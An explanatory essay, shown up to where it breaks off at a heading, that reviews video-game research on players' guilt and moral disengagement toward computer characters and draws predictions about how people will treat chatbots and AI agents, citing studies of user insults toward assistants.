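# What research on moral choices in video games predicts about the treatment of AI agents

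## The question and the terms it needs

For about two decades, psychologists and game researchers have studied when video game players are kind or cruel to computer-controlled characters, and when they feel guilty afterwards. People now also interact with computer-controlled partners at work and at home, such as chatbots, AI companions and coding agents. The game research offers predictions about how people will treat these systems, and researchers can test them with experiments and records of real use.

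A player of *Detroit: Become Human*, a game in which the player's decisions steer the story, might be unable to bring herself to shoot an android. Cayley MacArthur, Katja Rogers and Lennart Nacke studied how players of the game applied their real-world morals to such decisions. The University of Waterloo's short account of the work, *Real-Life Morals in Gaming* (2022), includes the phrase "I Don't Want to Shoot the Android" in its title. The android is a scripted character whose lines and possible fates were fixed by a writer before the player met it.

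Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, looked for mistreatment of the assistant in 777,453 English conversations from 2023. They count insults, threats and pressure to break the assistant's rules as mistreatment, and give "you're useless, you keep making the same mistake" as a paraphrased example of an insult. They estimate that 0.90% of user messages mistreated the assistant. The conversations come mostly from a website where visitors compare and probe models, so the figure is not a rate for everyday use.

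Insults look much more common when counted by person than by message. *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) reports that about a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted a chatbot. The figure comes from a company, Searchable. It analysed millions of anonymous messages sent between September 2025 and September 2026, according to *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026). A low rate per message and a high rate per person can both be right, because someone who sends thousands of messages is counted after a single outburst.

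### From game characters to AI agents

Getting from the player to the chatbot user takes an inference in three steps:

1. People treat game characters in regular patterns. They tend to feel guilty about harming a character without good reason, for example, and less so when the game supplies a reason.
2. The same patterns hold when the partner is an AI agent.
3. The way people treat AI agents has effects outside the exchange: on how people treat one another, on the data from which developers train later models, and on rules and social norms.

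Each step can fail independently of the others. The game findings may be weaker than they look. Hartmann argues in *The “Moral Disengagement in Violent Videogames” Model* that players respond to characters as social beings, but he also lists other possibilities, including that experienced players stop seeing the characters as social beings, or see only targets during intense play.

Alternatively, the patterns may be reliable in games but not extend to AI agents. Guilt about murdering a villager might depend on the village, the grieving family and the music, which are all absent when someone deals with a chatbot that has made mistakes in a spreadsheet.

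Even if people treat AI agents just as they treat game characters, the effects may be small, because people may keep that conduct separate from how they treat each other and developers may discard hostile conversations before training. If hostile conversations do reach the training data, they can affect later models, whether or not anyone predicted the hostility from game experiments.

Evidence for one claim therefore gives little support to the next. An experiment with a shooting game provides evidence about how people treat game characters. A log of insults shows how some people treat chatbots, but not whether game research could have predicted the insults.

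### Characters, agents and moral emotions

A non-player character, or NPC, is a game character that the computer controls, such as a shopkeeper, an enemy soldier, or the android in *Detroit*. Most NPCs follow a script. In a language-model NPC, a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text) generates the character's speech instead.

An AI agent is an AI system that converses or acts toward a goal over several steps, such as a chatbot, a companion or a coding agent. Researchers often use "agent" more broadly. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) includes robots, virtual humans and simple rule-based programs, so older findings about "agents" may not concern anything like a current chatbot.

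Guilt is the painful judgement that one has done something wrong ("I did a bad thing"), while shame concerns the whole self ("I am a bad person"). Psychologists usually associate guilt with apology and repair, and shame with the wish to hide. Game experiments do not always separate the two. In one that Hartmann describes, players whose opponents had committed only a minor offence reported more guilt, shame, nervousness and irritability than players whose opponents had done something condemnable.

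People foresee that they would feel guilty about an act, as Grizzard (2014) notes, and that may be enough to stop them. This makes guilt hard to measure. The player who spares the android may report no guilt at the end of the game because she avoided the act that would have caused it, so a questionnaire given after play would miss the guilt she anticipated.

Empathy is the capacity to share or understand what another seems to feel. Unlike guilt, it doesn't require wrongdoing, so a player can wince at a character's pain without having caused it. Moral disengagement is the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for eight ways of seeing a harmful act so that it doesn't seem to violate one's own moral standards.

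### Seeing a mind in a machine

Mind perception is the impression that something has a mind, and it has two dimensions. Agency is the apparent ability to plan and to act on purpose. Experience is the apparent ability to feel, whether pain, hunger or pleasure. A chess program may seem to have a good deal of agency and no experience, and a newborn baby the other way round. (An "AI agent" gets its name from what it does; "agency" in this psychological sense is what people perceive in it.)

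The two impressions may have different moral effects. In research that Hartmann reviews, the more people intuitively felt that an entity could experience things, the more inclined they were to protect it from destruction. If that holds for AI agents, users could be impressed by a coding agent that plans and finishes a long job but feel no urge to protect it, and yet feel very protective of a much less capable companion that seems hurt.

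Anthropomorphism means seeing human traits in something that is not human. It can be a considered belief, a passing feeling or little more than a habit. Someone who thanks a chatbot may think it appreciates the thanks, or may simply thank everyone. Hartmann similarly separates belief from feeling, arguing that players know a character is not real but also feel as if it were. What people say they believe about a character or a chatbot can therefore be a poor predictor of how they will behave toward it.

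### How large is a difference?

Researchers measure outcomes such as guilt and generosity on different scales. To compare results, they often use Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average.

Suppose 20 players shoot a helpless character, 20 others shoot an attacker, and all of them rate their guilt from 1 to 7. The first group averages 4.0 and the second 3.2, with a standard deviation of 1.6 in each. The difference of 0.8, divided by the standard deviation, is 0.5. Hedges' g reduces this slightly, because small samples tend to exaggerate such differences. With 40 people in two groups, the correction factor is 1 − 3/(4 × 38 − 1), or about 0.98, so g is 0.49.

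Researchers usually call a g of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even with a medium difference, the groups' scores overlap heavily. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen player who shot the helpless character would report more guilt than a randomly chosen player who shot the attacker only about 64 times in 100. A large g also doesn't show that a difference is morally important. It could arise when one group reports hardly any guilt and the other only slightly more, provided that people within each group answer much alike.

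### What NPCs and AI agents have in common

Game characters and AI agents both respond to what a person does, and responsiveness is one cue that makes an object seem to have a mind. Hartmann cites work that names three such cues: eyes or other sense organs, self-initiated movement, and reactions that depend on what others do. Most game characters have all three. A text chatbot has no eyes and doesn't move, but its replies fit the user's words far more closely than scripted dialogue can. Game studies give little guidance on whether close replies make up for the lack of a face, because game characters so often have one.

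Nobody has shown that either an NPC or an AI agent can feel anything. But people publicly debate whether AI systems might be conscious, and hardly anyone asks this about scripted NPCs.

Harm to game characters and AI agents also usually goes unpunished. A game may send guards after a thief, but the player can escape them by reloading a saved game. This has begun to change slightly for AI agents. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) introduced rules on abusive behaviour toward the company's Claude models, in force since 12 November 2026. Goa (2026) reports in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* that the rules cover only extreme cases of repeated cruelty with no discernible purpose, not ordinary frustration. Calling a chatbot useless because it keeps making the same mistake would fall well short of that threshold. Claude enforces the rules by ending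 the conversation.

### Where the comparison strains

Games have a fictional frame. Game scholars speak of a "magic circle" in which the game's rules bend or replace ordinary norms, so a player can treat a killing the designer asks for as a move in the game. Apart from role-play, most interactions with AI agents have no such frame, and it is hard to predict whether this should make people treat agents better or worse. Users can't excuse their behavior as only a game, which ought to make them gentler, but they also lack the story that gives players much of their reason to feel guilty.

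AI agents can fail at tasks the user needs done. SALT-NLP's *SWE-chat* (2026) is a collection of real sessions between software developers and coding agents. In 45.7% of the analysed turns with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. A correction is not abuse, and developers correct human colleagues too. But much of the abuse does seem to start with a failure. In Searchable's figures, as 葉 reports them, 52% of hostile messages followed an ignored instruction, a wrong or invented answer, or a misunderstood request. Experiments in which players shoot strangers have little to do with this kind of anger. The closest equivalent in games is perhaps anger at a computer-controlled ally that keeps blocking a doorway.

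A player of a scripted game picks from acts that a designer provided, so researchers can easily count cruel ones, such as shooting an android. Conversation with an AI agent is open-ended, so they must first decide what counts as cruelty. Zeng and colleagues ran two automatic detectors over the same 1.5 million user messages. One used a list of hostile phrasings aimed at the assistant, and the other was a general filter for harassing and hateful content. The two seldom flagged the same message. Much of what the filter caught came from users who were not attacking the chatbot but wanted it to produce something toxic, such as a racist joke.

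Games and chats also differ in what they retain. A player can undo a murder by reloading an earlier save. In a chat, earlier messages remain part of the system's input and influence its later replies, and some products carry information from one conversation into the next, so an exchange can gradually become hostile. Zeng and colleagues found that insults and threats built up over a session, while attempts to pressure the assistant into breaking its rules came mostly in the opening message.

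Finally, conversations with AI agents may be recorded. SWE-chat, for example, is a dataset of about 18,000 sessions with full transcripts, published for research. Game companies record play too, but how a player treats a scripted villager does not ordinarily affect how villagers talk in the next game. Conversations with AI systems can become training data, and Zeng and colleagues connect their measurements to the problem of how developers should filter hostile exchanges out of that data.

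### Behaviour and the question of consciousness

Researchers can study how people treat AI agents without settling whether AI systems are conscious, because the question is about people. The review by Zhou and colleagues, for example, covers 162 studies that compared artificial partners with human ones. It counts a system as an agent if the system filled a human's role and matched the human's performance at the task, regardless of the technology behind it. This definition includes studies in which a hidden person operated the supposed machine, because the comparison depends on what participants did when they believed their partner was artificial.

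Beliefs about consciousness still matter, because a user who suspects that a chatbot can suffer may treat it differently from one who is sure it cannot. Researchers can measure these beliefs by asking users about them. Whether the beliefs are true affects how people ought to treat AI systems, but researchers cannot find that out by counting insults or measuring guilt.

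## Why players can feel guilt toward characters they know are not real

In interviews, most players say that violence in games doesn't make them feel bad because they know it isn't really happening. That would explain how someone can shoot hundreds of soldiers in an evening without remorse. But many players also feel uneasy about shooting innocent children in a game, and the children are no more real than the soldiers. Hartmann developed his model of violent games to explain both reactions. He makes four claims:

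1. While playing, people automatically perceive characters as social beings with minds of their own, whatever they say about the characters afterwards.
2. People grow up learning that social beings deserve decent treatment, so they tend to feel that characters deserve it too.
3. Harming a character without good reason therefore causes guilt or distress, which spoils the fun.
4. Violent games are meant to be fun, so they often contain disengagement cues, features that make the violence seem acceptable. Players who respond to these cues can enjoy it.

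Hartmann supports the claim about perception with studies from outside games. One was a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people gave a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. Participants in the virtual version felt as if they were hurting a virtual character, even though they knew this was impossible. In another study, a video of someone apparently torturing a robot caused more bodily arousal and more concern than an ordinary video of the robot.

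When people perceive something as social, they give it a moral standing that objects lack, so kicking a child is forbidden everywhere but nobody feels guilty about kicking a rock. Hartmann cites a study in which younger participants based this standing on whether a being could suffer, while older ones gave more weight to whether it could think. If that holds for AI agents, adults might give some consideration to a coding agent that seems to reason, even if it never seems hurt.

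Experiments broadly support the claim that players can feel guilt toward characters they know are not real. *Testing Moral Disengagement and Proteus Effect Predictions on Feelings of Guilt* (Huang-Isherwood and Peña, 2021) adds support from 179 participants. The distress may not depend on playing. *Game Violence and Moral Distress* (Wagener and Melzer, 2024) reports an online experiment in which watching a violent game clip or reading a violent text caused more moral distress than watching a non-violent video.

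The core of Hartmann's model is its claim about disengagement cues. Players enjoy shooting soldiers, he argues, mainly because the game gives them a good reason to shoot, and only secondarily because the soldiers are unreal. The model therefore predicts that players will feel uncomfortable again when a game gives them no such reason. One of Hartmann's examples is "No Russian", a mission in *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* in which the player joins a massacre of civilians at an airport. The mission troubled many players. Hartmann limits the model to games that people play for carefree fun, whereas the makers of *Spec Ops: The Line*, which shows in detail what the player's white phosphorus shells have done to their victims, wanted to bother players.

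### Knowing and feeling at the same time

Hartmann attributes the gap between what players say and what they feel to two kinds of mental processing. In the fast, automatic kind, a face, a voice or a movement makes players feel that someone is there. In the slower kind, players use what they know to conclude that the character is a computer's product. Both happen during play, so players can feel that someone is there even while they believe the character is not real.

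Hartmann's account is a cautious version of media equation theory, in which Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass proposed that people treat computers and other media as if they were real people or places. They reasoned that the human brain had not evolved to deal with such technology. Hartmann thinks the theory holds only when people respond without considering what they know, and that their responses weaken when they keep in mind that a character is artificial. He cites an experiment in which a virtual agent or a real person lashed out at participants. Both outbursts caused stress, but the real person's caused much more. He suggests that people generally respond to artificial characters much as they do to real people, but less intensely.

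In 2017 Hartmann thought that players' knowledge that the characters are not real often receded into the background during play, but he has since given it a larger role. Hartmann and Hofer (2022) argue in *I Know It Is Not Real (And That Matters)* that the belief "this is not really happening" starts when someone deliberately opens a game or puts on a headset, and never falls below a certain baseline. The feeling that someone is there persists, but it has weaker effects. They compare the belief to the glass between a zoo visitor and a poisonous spider, which leaves the spider looking the same but makes it much less threatening.

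In one experiment that Hartmann and Hofer cite, all participants saw the same animated face. Its gaze caused less arousal in those who thought it was a picture on a screen than in those who thought it was a person looking through a window. In a virtual reality study, participants who stayed more aware that a frightening height was virtual were less afraid and more likely to jump off a plank. This is only a correlation, and bolder people may find it easier to keep that awareness. Still, Hartmann and Hofer suggest that the same awareness could free people to harass or troll.

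It is uncertain how far this applies to AI agents. A player knows that the murder in the game isn't happening, whereas a developer who berates a coding agent knows that the insults and her broken program are real, though she may believe that nobody is hurt. Game research can't show whether her belief weakens guilt as much as the player's does.

A chatbot also lacks the body that game characters usually have. In his slides on *Social Presence* (2024), Hartmann allows that people could sense a mind without a body, which they would experience as the presence of another intelligence or spirit. A text chatbot seems to fit that description.

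### Bandura's eight mechanisms

Bandura argued that moral standards restrain people only when something activates them. Hartmann applies all eight of Bandura's mechanisms of moral disengagement to games. The table gives an example of each, followed by what an AI user might say. The AI column is inference, and the quotations in it are invented.

Several of the game examples come from *A Conceptual Critique of the Use of Moral Disengagement Theory*, in which Kjeldgaard-Christiansen (2019) denies that they show moral disengagement. The *Metro Exodus* example comes from *Players' Moral Decisions in Virtual Worlds* (Melzer and Holl, 2020).

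| Mechanism | Example from a game | Possible counterpart in AI use (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification: the act serves a higher purpose | In *Halo 3*, the player kills aliens who aim to exterminate humanity | "I'm threatening it to find safety flaws" |
| Euphemistic labelling: a mild name disguises the act | In *Modern Warfare 2*, a captain tells the player to "take out" enemy soldiers | "It's not bullying, it's prompt engineering" |
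| Advantageous comparison: the victim has done something worse | Shooting soldiers seems mild beside the torture camp they defend | "I called it an idiot, but it deleted a week's work" |
| Attribution of blame: the victim brought it on itself | Zombies in *Left 4 Dead* often attack first | "It deserved it, it broke my code" |
| Displacement of responsibility: someone in authority is responsible | The captain gives the order and the player carries it out | "The company allows it, so it must be fine" |
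| Diffusion of responsibility: others do it too | The player's companions in *Left 4 Dead* are also shooting | "Everyone swears at chatbots" |
| Disregard or distortion of consequences: the harm is out of sight | Dead bodies soon disappear | "It won't remember any of this" |
| Dehumanization: the victim is not a person | Fanatics in *Metro Exodus* wear gear that covers most of their faces | "It's only autocomplete" |

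In games, designers supply many of these excuses. Chatbot users would more often have to find their own, though a product might provide some that nobody intended. For example, a user can treat a chatbot's apology for a mistake as an admission of fault, or take its statement that it has no feelings as a reason to think that insults do no harm.

### How common are the cues in games?

Hartmann and two colleagues looked for disengagement cues, features that could reduce players' moral concern, in top-ranked first-person shooters, where the player sees the action through the shooter's eyes. Coders judged short segments of 14 games by Hartmann's later count, or 17 by Kjeldgaard-Christiansen's. The most common cues were distorted consequences, dehumanization and moral justification. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen objects that the study did not test whether any of these cues reduced players' moral concern.

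A larger analysis, *In the army now* (Breuer, Festl and Quandt, 2011), covers 189 military shooters from 1992 to early 2011. Of these, 77 are about an identifiable real war, and 49 of those 77 (64%) are about the Second World War. Hartmann writes that 64% of the games take place in that war, which offers players a clearly good side and a clearly evil one, but the 49 games are only about a quarter of all 189.

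Breuer and colleagues coded the games from reviews and Wikipedia articles, without playing them. They concluded that story campaigns usually have identifiable good and evil sides, and that almost all the games portray the consequences of violence unrealistically. They also give practical reasons for choosing the Second World War as a setting. It is long past and involved a lot of infantry combat, and early game software struggled to draw the jungle a Vietnam game needs. So a game's setting can provide moral justification even if its designers chose it for other reasons.

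### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is the players' own view that it is just a game. This view fits the evidence better if knowing that the characters are unreal reduces guilt without removing it. If that knowledge removed guilt, players would feel none about any character, but in the experiments guilt varied with the reason for the shooting. The weaker version is also close to Hartmann and Hofer's account.

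Kjeldgaard-Christiansen's objection is more fundamental. Bandura's theory is about people who commit a real wrong and describe it to themselves as acceptable. He argues that the zombies in *Left 4 Dead* are mindless killers in the world of the game, not people disguised as monsters, so shooting them is self-defence. Moral disengagement cannot occur because the player's moral concern was never engaged.

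He also argues that many supposed cues have other explanations. A captain says "take out" because soldiers talk that way. Bodies disappear from *Left 4 Dead* to save computer memory, and PC players can keep them visible longer by raising the graphics settings. The companions who supposedly diffuse responsibility are characters the player wants to protect. Most violent series have become more graphic over time, when they should have become less so if players preferred clean violence. He concedes that the theory may apply better to games about real wars, which can leave out or distort what happened.

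Kjeldgaard-Christiansen's objection holds against much of the research that counts disengagement cues in games. If a coder records a cue whenever a game contains monsters, the count is weak evidence about players' consciences. The objection also weakens some of the experimental evidence, because both accounts can explain why players who defend a torture camp feel guiltier than players who attack it. Another experiment that Hartmann describes is harder for Kjeldgaard-Christiansen to explain. Players, especially the more empathic ones, felt guiltier about shooting characters when they knew details such as the characters' names, jobs and family status. Those details make a victim more of an individual without obviously making the shooting less justified.

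Most conversations with AI agents take place outside any story, so here the objection depends on what AI systems are actually like. A user who says that a chatbot is only software and feels nothing may be describing the situation correctly. In that case, if insulting something without feelings wrongs nobody, the user is not morally disengaging. But if the chatbot does have feelings, the same words are a standard example of dehumanization. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about the user's own standards. A user who would be ashamed if a colleague read the conversation, but tells himself he was only testing the system, is making an excuse by his own standards.

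Garry Young and Monica Whitty offer a third account, which Hartmann sees as similar to his own. They propose that players accept an act in a game if its equivalent is sometimes permissible in real life, as killing is in war, or if the game itself permits it. *BioShock*, for example, lets the player kill young girls to gain energy. Players tend to reject acts that could never be justified in real life, such as rape. If this account applies to AI agents, users' judgments would depend more on the kind of act than on any sign that the agent has a mind. Users might think it acceptable to snap at a chatbot, as an impatient manager might snap at an assistant, but not to act out a rape with the chatbot.

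Hartmann also mentions that some players may enjoy violence because it feels wrong and nobody will punish them for it, so guilt might be part of the appeal for them.

### Predictions for AI agents

Hartmann's model yields five predictions about AI agents. These predictions, like the expectations attributed to the rival accounts, are all inferred from games.

1. **People will treat AI agents decently unless they have a reason not to.** Fitting replies should be enough to make an agent feel like a social being. If people think of it as only software, they may be polite from habit but should stop once rudeness is useful or amusing. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen's argument suggests indifference, because a chatbot without a story may never engage moral concern. Young and Whitty would expect users to follow the manners of comparable human encounters. There is some support for decency in *Taming Toxic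 Talk* (2026), a study of people who post toxic comments online. They treated chatbots as legitimate conversation partners, and those who tried trolling soon got bored and gave up. Boredom isn't guilt, however, so the result only partly supports Hartmann.

2. **People will feel less guilty about mistreating an agent that they can blame for something.** An agent that has ignored an instruction should get harsher treatment than one that has done nothing wrong, and its user should regret the harshness less. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen would expect the same but call it a judgement about what the agent deserves. On the "only software" view, failures should make users angrier but leave their guilt unchanged, at or near zero. Young and Whitty's account implies a limit: a failure might excuse a rebuke, as it does at work, but not a death threat.

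3. **People will show more restraint toward an agent that seems able to feel.** People tend to protect what seems able to feel, and AI agents should be no exception. The "only software" view predicts no difference. People who want a reaction may even do the opposite. *Taming Toxic Talk* suggests that unflappable chatbots give trolls little incentive, so an agent that seemed wounded might attract more abuse from them.

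4. **Guilt will fade with repetition.** The five-day experiment in *Repeated Play Reduces Video Games' Ability to Elicit Guilt* found this for a violent game, and the effect extended to a different violent game, though the University at Buffalo (2016) called the cause a mystery. Medical Xpress' *Violent video games eventually lose their ability to produce guilt in gamers* (2016) gives two possible explanations: players become numb to violence, or they come to see the game as artificial. The difference matters for AI agents. If users have become numb, guilt should stay low when they switch to a new agent. If they have learned to see one agent as artificial, a more lifelike one might bring the guilt back. Hartmann and Hofer complicate the second explanation, because they expect familiarity to make people less aware of the technology, as they encounter fewer surprises. Young and Whitty's account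 suggests that taboo acts should go on feeling wrong however often people repeat them.

5. **Cues in the moment will outweigh the knowledge that an agent is only software.** Melzer and Holl argue that players can switch between moral engagement and disengagement within a fraction of a second, for instance when an enemy drops his weapon and begs for mercy. Similarly, a user in the middle of a tirade might soften when the agent apologises, without changing her mind about what it is. The "only software" view predicts that her beliefs will guide her behaviour throughout. Hartmann and Hofer's later account lies in between: cues should shift behaviour in the same direction as they do between people, but by less. To test this, researchers could vary the cues and the users' beliefs separately and compare the size of the effects.

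## Experiments in which players harm game characters

Most of the evidence for Hartmann's model comes from laboratory experiments. A participant, usually a student, spends 5 to 15 minutes shooting or upsetting game characters and then rates how guilty she feels. The researchers vary, for example, the reason for the violence or what players know about the victims, and compare the ratings.

Hartmann (2011), in *Is virtual violence a morally problematic behavior?*, treats players' guilt as a sign of how they see the characters. If guilt depends on whether the victims are villains or innocents, and more empathic people feel more of it, players are probably responding to the characters as social beings.

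### Attacking or defending a torture camp

In *It's Okay to Shoot a Character*, Hartmann and Vorderer (2010) ran two experiments to find out which disengagement cues reduce guilt. In each experiment, they varied two factors, each with two versions, and compared the four combinations (a 2×2 design).

One experiment used a modified version of *Operation Flashpoint*, a military shooter. All players watched an opening scene in which UN soldiers approached a torture camp. The researchers then randomly assigned each player to attack the camp as a UN soldier or defend it as a paramilitary soldier. The defenders felt guiltier than the attackers.

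Other researchers have found the same pattern. Grizzard, Tamborini and colleagues (2014), in *Being Bad in a Video Game Can Make Us Morally Sensitive*, had students play a terrorist or a UN soldier for about ten minutes. The students then rated how much regret they felt, how sorry they were about something they had done, and how strongly they felt they had done something wrong. Huang-Isherwood and Peña asked the same three questions after their own game, in which players were either thieves shooting at police officers or police officers shooting at thieves in a luxury department store. In both experiments, players in the unjustified role (terrorist or thief) felt about half a standard deviation guiltier.

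Two further experiments varied only the backstory of the player's character. In *How Do Video Games Elicit Guilt in Players?* (Ahn, Grizzard and Lee, 2021), participants played a seven-minute chapter of *Heavy Rain*, a game about the hunt for a serial killer. They controlled Scott Shelby, who questions a murder victim's mother until she cries. Some had read that Shelby was a detective hired by a victim's family, and others that he was the killer covering his tracks. In *Eliciting guilt in virtual reality games* (Ahn and Noh, 2024), participants played a virtual reality shooter for five minutes, fighting drug dealers as either a police officer gathering evidence or a mercenary out to rob them. The assigned role had no significant indirect effect on guilt in either experiment, that is, no significant effect through other measured responses, such as how moral the character seemed.

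| Experiment | Players analysed | Roles | Mean guilt | Effect of role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grizzard and colleagues | 68 | Terrorist or UN soldier | 4.55 or 3.24 | d = 0.51 |
| Huang-Isherwood and Peña | 179 | Gang member or police officer | 2.51 or 1.90, on a scale from 1 to 5 | d = 0.53 |
| Ahn and colleagues | 101 | Killer or detective | Not reported by role | Indirect effect not significant (p = 0.09) |
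| Ahn and Noh | 97 | Mercenary or police officer | 1.89 across both roles, on a scale that ends at 7 | Indirect effect not significant (p = 0.23) |

Cohen's d is Hedges' g without the correction for small samples, which makes little difference here. The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published figures, run from about 0.03 to 0.99 for the terrorist game and from 0.23 to 0.83 for the department store.

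The results may be mixed because only some of the experiments changed the victims along with the player's role. Changing the player's side at the torture camp or in the department store also changed the victims, but the victims stayed the same in *Heavy Rain* and the virtual reality shooter. Guilt may depend more on whom players harm than on the role they play. Huang-Isherwood and Peña note that their experiment can't separate the two. They propose one that could, in which police officers and gang members would each shoot at both groups.

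Players may also feel less responsible for what a villain does. Ahn and colleagues found that players who thought Shelby was more moral were more likely to see his actions as their own, and that players who saw the actions as their own felt guiltier. These links are correlations, since the researchers manipulated only the backstory. Playing a villain could therefore raise guilt because the act looks worse, but also lower it because the player feels less responsible.

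### Which cues reduced guilt

Hartmann and Vorderer also examined cues other than a just cause. In the torture camp experiment, players felt less guilty if they perceived less mayhem or thought of the situation as only a game or an experiment. Distorting the portrayal of the consequences made no difference. In the other experiment, players who were familiar with the game felt less guilty and enjoyed it more. But it made no difference whether the opponents looked human or were to blame for anything.

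A 2×2 experiment varies only two things, so Hartmann and Vorderer must have measured some of these factors rather than manipulated them, probably including perceived mayhem. Noticing less mayhem may have made players feel less guilty, or feeling little guilt may have made them pay less attention to the mayhem.

Hartmann and Vorderer concluded from their 2010 experiments that opponents' blameworthiness had no effect. Later accounts distort this result. Hartmann reports in his 2017 article that players felt guiltier when their opponents' offence was minor, and Huang-Isherwood and Peña cite the 2010 experiments as evidence that blameworthy opponents reduce guilt. Hartmann's 2017 article also counts the portrayal of consequences among the cues that work, although in 2010 only the perception of less mayhem was associated with lower guilt.

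This weakens the prediction that people will feel less guilty about mistreating an AI agent that they can blame. The best remaining support from these experiments is the torture camp, where the UN soldiers' opponents were defending torture. But the soldiers were also rescuing people, which a user who insults a chatbot over a wrong answer is not doing.

The results for enjoyment were also mixed. Hartmann and Vorderer concluded that disengagement cues can both increase and reduce enjoyment, which fits poorly with a model in which the cues exist to make violence fun. However, Ahn and Noh did find that players who felt guiltier enjoyed the game less.

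### Monsters, and victims with a life story

Hartmann describes two experiments by Lin that produced clearer effects. In the 2010 experiment, players felt guiltier on average when they played a morally unjustified character than when they played a justified one. In the 2011 experiment, players who fought monsters reported less guilt and shame, and more enjoyment, than players who fought humans.

The monster result seems to contradict Hartmann and Vorderer's finding that a nonhuman appearance had no effect. This may be because they changed only how the opponents looked, whereas monsters may also differ from humans in what they want and can feel. If so, people's treatment of AI agents should depend less on a humanlike face than on what people think the agents want and can feel. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen's point about self-defence could also explain the lower guilt about harming monsters.

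Hartmann, Toz and Brandon (2010) looked at the player's empathy and what the player knew about the victim. They first reanalysed the torture camp data and found that playing the unjustified role produced more guilt, particularly in more empathic players. This isn't a replication because it used the same data.

In their new experiment, players felt guiltier about shooting characters whose names, jobs, family status and personal preferences they knew. This was again especially true of the more empathic players.

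This is the game experiment most relevant to AI agents with names and personalities. But players received all the details together, so the experiment can't show how much effect a name has on its own. A job and a family also imply that other people would suffer from the character's death, and a chatbot usually has neither.

### Giving electric shocks to a virtual woman

People may not notice that they feel guilty, or may not admit it. Slater, Antley and colleagues therefore also recorded heart rate, sweating and behaviour in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (2006). All their participants knew that neither the victim nor the shocks were real.

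Each participant sat in a virtual reality room and read out memory questions to a life-sized virtual woman, the Learner. She answered wrongly 20 times, and each time the participant had to turn up the voltage and press a button to shock her. Twenty-three participants could see and hear the Learner behind a partition throughout. She showed growing discomfort, protested that she had never agreed to this, and slumped forward at the second-last shock. The other 11 saw her only for a few seconds at the start. After that, her answers appeared as text and she never protested.

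All 11 participants in the text group gave every shock, as did 17 of the 23 who could see the Learner. The other six stopped early, three of them with only one shock left. With groups this small, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (an exact test on these figures gives p = 0.15). But 12 of the 23 who could see the Learner had wanted to stop, compared with only one of the 11 in the text group, and that difference is statistically significant. Five of those 12 knew Milgram's study well, but Slater and colleagues found no significant effect of that knowledge.

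Average heart rate in the visible group rose from 70 beats per minute at rest to 74 early in the session and 78 by the end. In the text group, it rose from 78 to 82 at first, then fell to 79.

Near the end, the Learner stopped answering. The rules counted silence as a wrong answer, so participants had no reason to wait, but those who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before declaring her answer incorrect, compared with 7 seconds in the text group. Eight people in the visible group repeated the question, and one called "Hello?" to her and told the experimenter that she wasn't answering. Some of the waiting may have been ordinary patience, because the visible Learner had sometimes paused before answering earlier questions, as if thinking. But two participants also stressed the correct answers while reading them out, and later admitted they had been trying to help her.

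Many participants said their reactions had surprised them. Some had to keep reassuring themselves that nothing was really happening. Even so, the responses were weaker than in Milgram's experiments, and the Learner's protests were milder too. One man said he wasn't too upset because she hadn't screamed at him or insulted him.

The study has several weaknesses. Slater and colleagues assigned people to the two groups arbitrarily rather than by a formal random procedure. They also left out one participant who had stopped after five shocks and another who had decided beforehand to leave early, so the reported figures may understate how many people stop. They measured stress rather than guilt, and an unpleasant situation can cause stress even in people who don't feel they have done wrong.

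The text-only Learner is hard to compare with a chatbot, mainly because she never objected. That may explain the weaker reactions to her better than the missing face and voice do. Slater and colleagues say they don't know what would have happened if she had protested through text, as a chatbot would. In a pilot with three participants, they tried the reverse, a visible Learner who showed no discomfort. One participant thought he saw discomfort anyway and felt uneasy about continuing.

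Participants read in their instructions that discomfort might motivate the virtual woman to remember the words better, and none of them questioned this. A user who threatens a chatbot to get better answers has a similar rationale. It may make threats easier for the user, as a good cause made shooting easier in the torture camp game, but this is a guess that researchers could test.

### Five days of play

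Experienced players tend to report less guilt, but this could be because playing reduces guilt or because people who feel little guilt play more. To separate these possibilities, *Repeated Play Reduces Video Games' Ability to Elicit Guilt* (Grizzard, Tamborini, Sherry and Weber, 2017) had the same people play repeatedly.

Participants played the modified *Operation Flashpoint* for four days, some always as UN soldiers and others always as terrorists. On the fifth day, everyone played a terrorist in a different game, which Huang-Isherwood and Peña identify as *Call of Duty*.

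Over the first four days, participants who played as terrorists reported more guilt than those who played as UN soldiers, but the game produced less guilt as people replayed it. On the fifth day, those who had played as terrorists felt less guilty about the new game than those who had played as UN soldiers. The decline therefore seems to have extended beyond the game they had repeated.

The fifth-day results also help to narrow down the cause. Both groups had spent four days shooting people in almost the same game, so if players had just become numb to violence or had learned to see games as artificial, the two groups should have felt about equally guilty. They differed because only the players who had been terrorists had practice at being in the wrong. Those players may, however, have learned more thoroughly to tell themselves that it was only a game, because they had more guilt to get rid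 of.

Another explanation is that the terrorists' guilt had not fallen by the fifth day, and the UN soldiers felt unusually guilty because they had suddenly changed from rescuers into terrorists. A third group that played only on the fifth day, as terrorists, would help distinguish the two explanations. If the former terrorists felt less guilty than these newcomers, habituation would be the better explanation. If the former UN soldiers felt guiltier than the newcomers, the sudden change of role would explain at least part of the difference.

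The reported results concern guilt in games, and don't show that players care less about people. A longer experiment by Lengersdorff and colleagues, published in *eLife*, tested whether they do. The Debrief reports that players' empathy did not measurably change, and did not differ significantly between players whose goal was to kill characters and those who had to photograph them.

### Who feels less guilt

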